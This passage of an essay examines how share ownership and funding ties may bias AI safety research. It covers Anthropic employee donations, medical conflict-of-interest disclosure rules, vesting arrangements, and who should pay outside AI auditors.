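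There are several replies to the worry about dependence. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that Tuna and Moskovitz founded. He argues that philanthropy can act before regulators do. In July 2026 he told an audience that there was plenty of room for other funders, and that he didn't expect his organisation to dominate. Governments and foundations with no stake in AI companies also fund safety work. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who leads an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their donations, have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

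The prospect of donations hasn't silenced Anthropic's critics so far. Nolan reports that some prominent safety researchers broke with the company shortly before its debut. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. But these criticisms came before most of the money had reached any charity. A better test would be whether groups that receive large gifts are still as critical two or three years later.

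One critic of the donations has proposed a similar test. If the worry is justified, money from Anthropic shares should make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years. Groups that call for binding limits on AI companies should also grow more slowly than the rest. The worry was unjustified if most funding comes from outside the industry and independent findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic. The test needs a reliable count of today's funding, and slower growth could have other causes, such as weaker research.

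The donations may also never arrive. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* warns that Anthropic's value could collapse or its staff could spend their wealth on themselves. Safety groups that had hired in expectation of the donations would then have to cut back.

### Disclosure rules from medicine

Medicine has long required some researchers to declare shares. In the United States, a company asking the Food and Drug Administration to approve a drug must report any outside investigator who held more than $50,000 of its shares during the trial or in the year after it. If the company is unlisted, it must report a holding of any size. Researchers with grants from the US Public Health Service must tell their institution about shares in a related listed company if those shares, plus any payments from the company in the past year, exceed $5,000. The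 institution then has to manage any conflict, for example by appointing an independent monitor or requiring the researcher to sell the shares.

Both rules leave out the shareholders who matter most for AI safety, researchers who own stock in their employer. A drug company has to say which investigators are its employees, but it doesn't have to report their shares. The rule on grants exempts a researcher's shares in the company that employs her. If AI regulators copied these rules unchanged, they would cover a professor who tested Gemini while owning $60,000 of Alphabet stock, but not an Anthropic tester with $5 million of Anthropic stock.

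The main reporting standard for randomised trials covers employees. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, ask all authors to declare financial ties, including stock and options. In their example of a good declaration, three authors state that they work full-time for Merck and that they own its stock. Declaring the two separately would help anyone trying to distinguish the effect of shares from that of employment.

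Under the standard, trial reports should also describe the funder's role in designing, running, analysing and reporting the trial, including whether the funder had the final say. An AI company publishing safety tests could similarly report how many testers held shares, grouped into broad bands of value, and who decided which results to release. No leading AI company appears to do this.

Compliance might be poor without checks. Hopewell and colleagues cite a study that found undisclosed conflicts for 50% of 203 authors on industry-funded trials and 30% of 115 authors on other trials. Researchers could uncover these conflicts because public databases record many payments to doctors. Nobody keeps a similar database of AI researchers' shares, but the companies know what they have granted, so an auditor could check the researchers' declarations fairly easily.

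Disclosing researchers' holdings leaves the financial incentive in place, and experiments suggest that disclosure can make advice more or less biased, depending on what advisers see as normal. Its main value may be in letting outsiders compare the work of people with large and small holdings. Pre-registering safety tests would instead address employers' control over research, by making it harder for a company to hide results it dislikes.

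### Shares for people who leave, and longer waits for people who stay

The most basic protection for people who leave is a promise never to cancel vested equity, which OpenAI made after the scandal over its exit agreements. A stronger version would write the promise into every grant and guarantee former staff the same access to tender offers as current staff. This would limit the company's control over what former employees say, though they would still lose money if their criticism lowered the share price.

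Unvested shares still give researchers a reason to stay quiet and keep their jobs. A company could let someone who resigns over a documented safety concern keep the shares due to vest over the next year. For the imaginary Anthropic researcher, that would be 24,000 shares, worth about $2 million at the offer price. People leaving for other reasons would be tempted to invent a concern, so an independent panel would have to judge each claim. No AI company appears to offer this.

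Later vesting would tie researchers to the company for longer, but it might make them more careful. In the earlier example, a shareholder who could sell after a quarter of the danger had passed gained from a delay only if it had more than a 32% chance of averting an accident. If she had to wait until three quarters had passed, that threshold would fall to about 11%, though harm to outsiders would still count for little in her decision.

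The experiments on restricted stock don't clearly show whether a longer wait makes people more willing to report problems. The case for a longer wait is stronger for chief executives, since Edmans and colleagues found that they cut investment when their shares were about to vest. By contrast, OpenAI has ended its one-year wait for new staff. Anthropic's lockup delays sales only temporarily.

Others have suggested tying pay to something besides the share price. One proposal, "windfall equity", would pay out only if AI safely brought huge benefits to the world. The payout might be decades away, and staff could disagree about whether the company had earned it.

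Another idea is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove their warnings right, and then give them a huge prize. Only people with other income could afford to wait, and whoever supplied that income could influence them. And if the company heeded a warning and prevented the accident, it would be hard to prove that the warning had been right.

### Outside auditors and who pays them

An outside auditor can judge a model without owning any of the company's shares. US rules already bar accountants who audit a listed company from investing in it. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

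Illinois has gone further by becoming the first US state to require independent audits of large developers. The audits will be annual from 2028 under the state's new law, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Companies normally pay the auditors they hire, and would probably do so under the accord. The same could happen in Illinois if the state lets each developer choose its own auditor. An auditor who hopes to earn $5 million a year from a company for ten years has $50 million at stake, more than most safety researchers hold in shares. The auditors studied by Moore and colleagues were more lenient when they imagined that the company had hired them. Outside audits could therefore remove the effect of shares but leave much of the bias that comes from working for the company.

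Someone other than the audited company could choose and pay the auditor. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly selected some factories to have their auditors assigned at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the factories then polluted less.

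Those changes were made together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Pollution is also easier to measure a second time than an AI model's danger. But AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors and have a second team repeat some of their tests.

Auditors also need enough access to examine a model closely and the power to report what they find. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit. METR had signed confidentiality agreements, it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect the release. These conditions would have limited an auditor who owned no shares just as much.

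Anthropic has agreed to accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its stock market filing. Being inside should give them much better access, but daily contact with staff could also make them more sympathetic to the company. Fixed terms and a different employer to return to might help, as long as that employer doesn't need the company's business.

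Some people in the US are already discussing what states could require next, including accreditation for auditors, safety standards and compulsory third-party evaluations (Hashim, *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*). Accreditation could give auditors a reason to be strict even when the company they audit pays them, because an auditor who approved a model with an obvious danger could lose the right to audit anyone.
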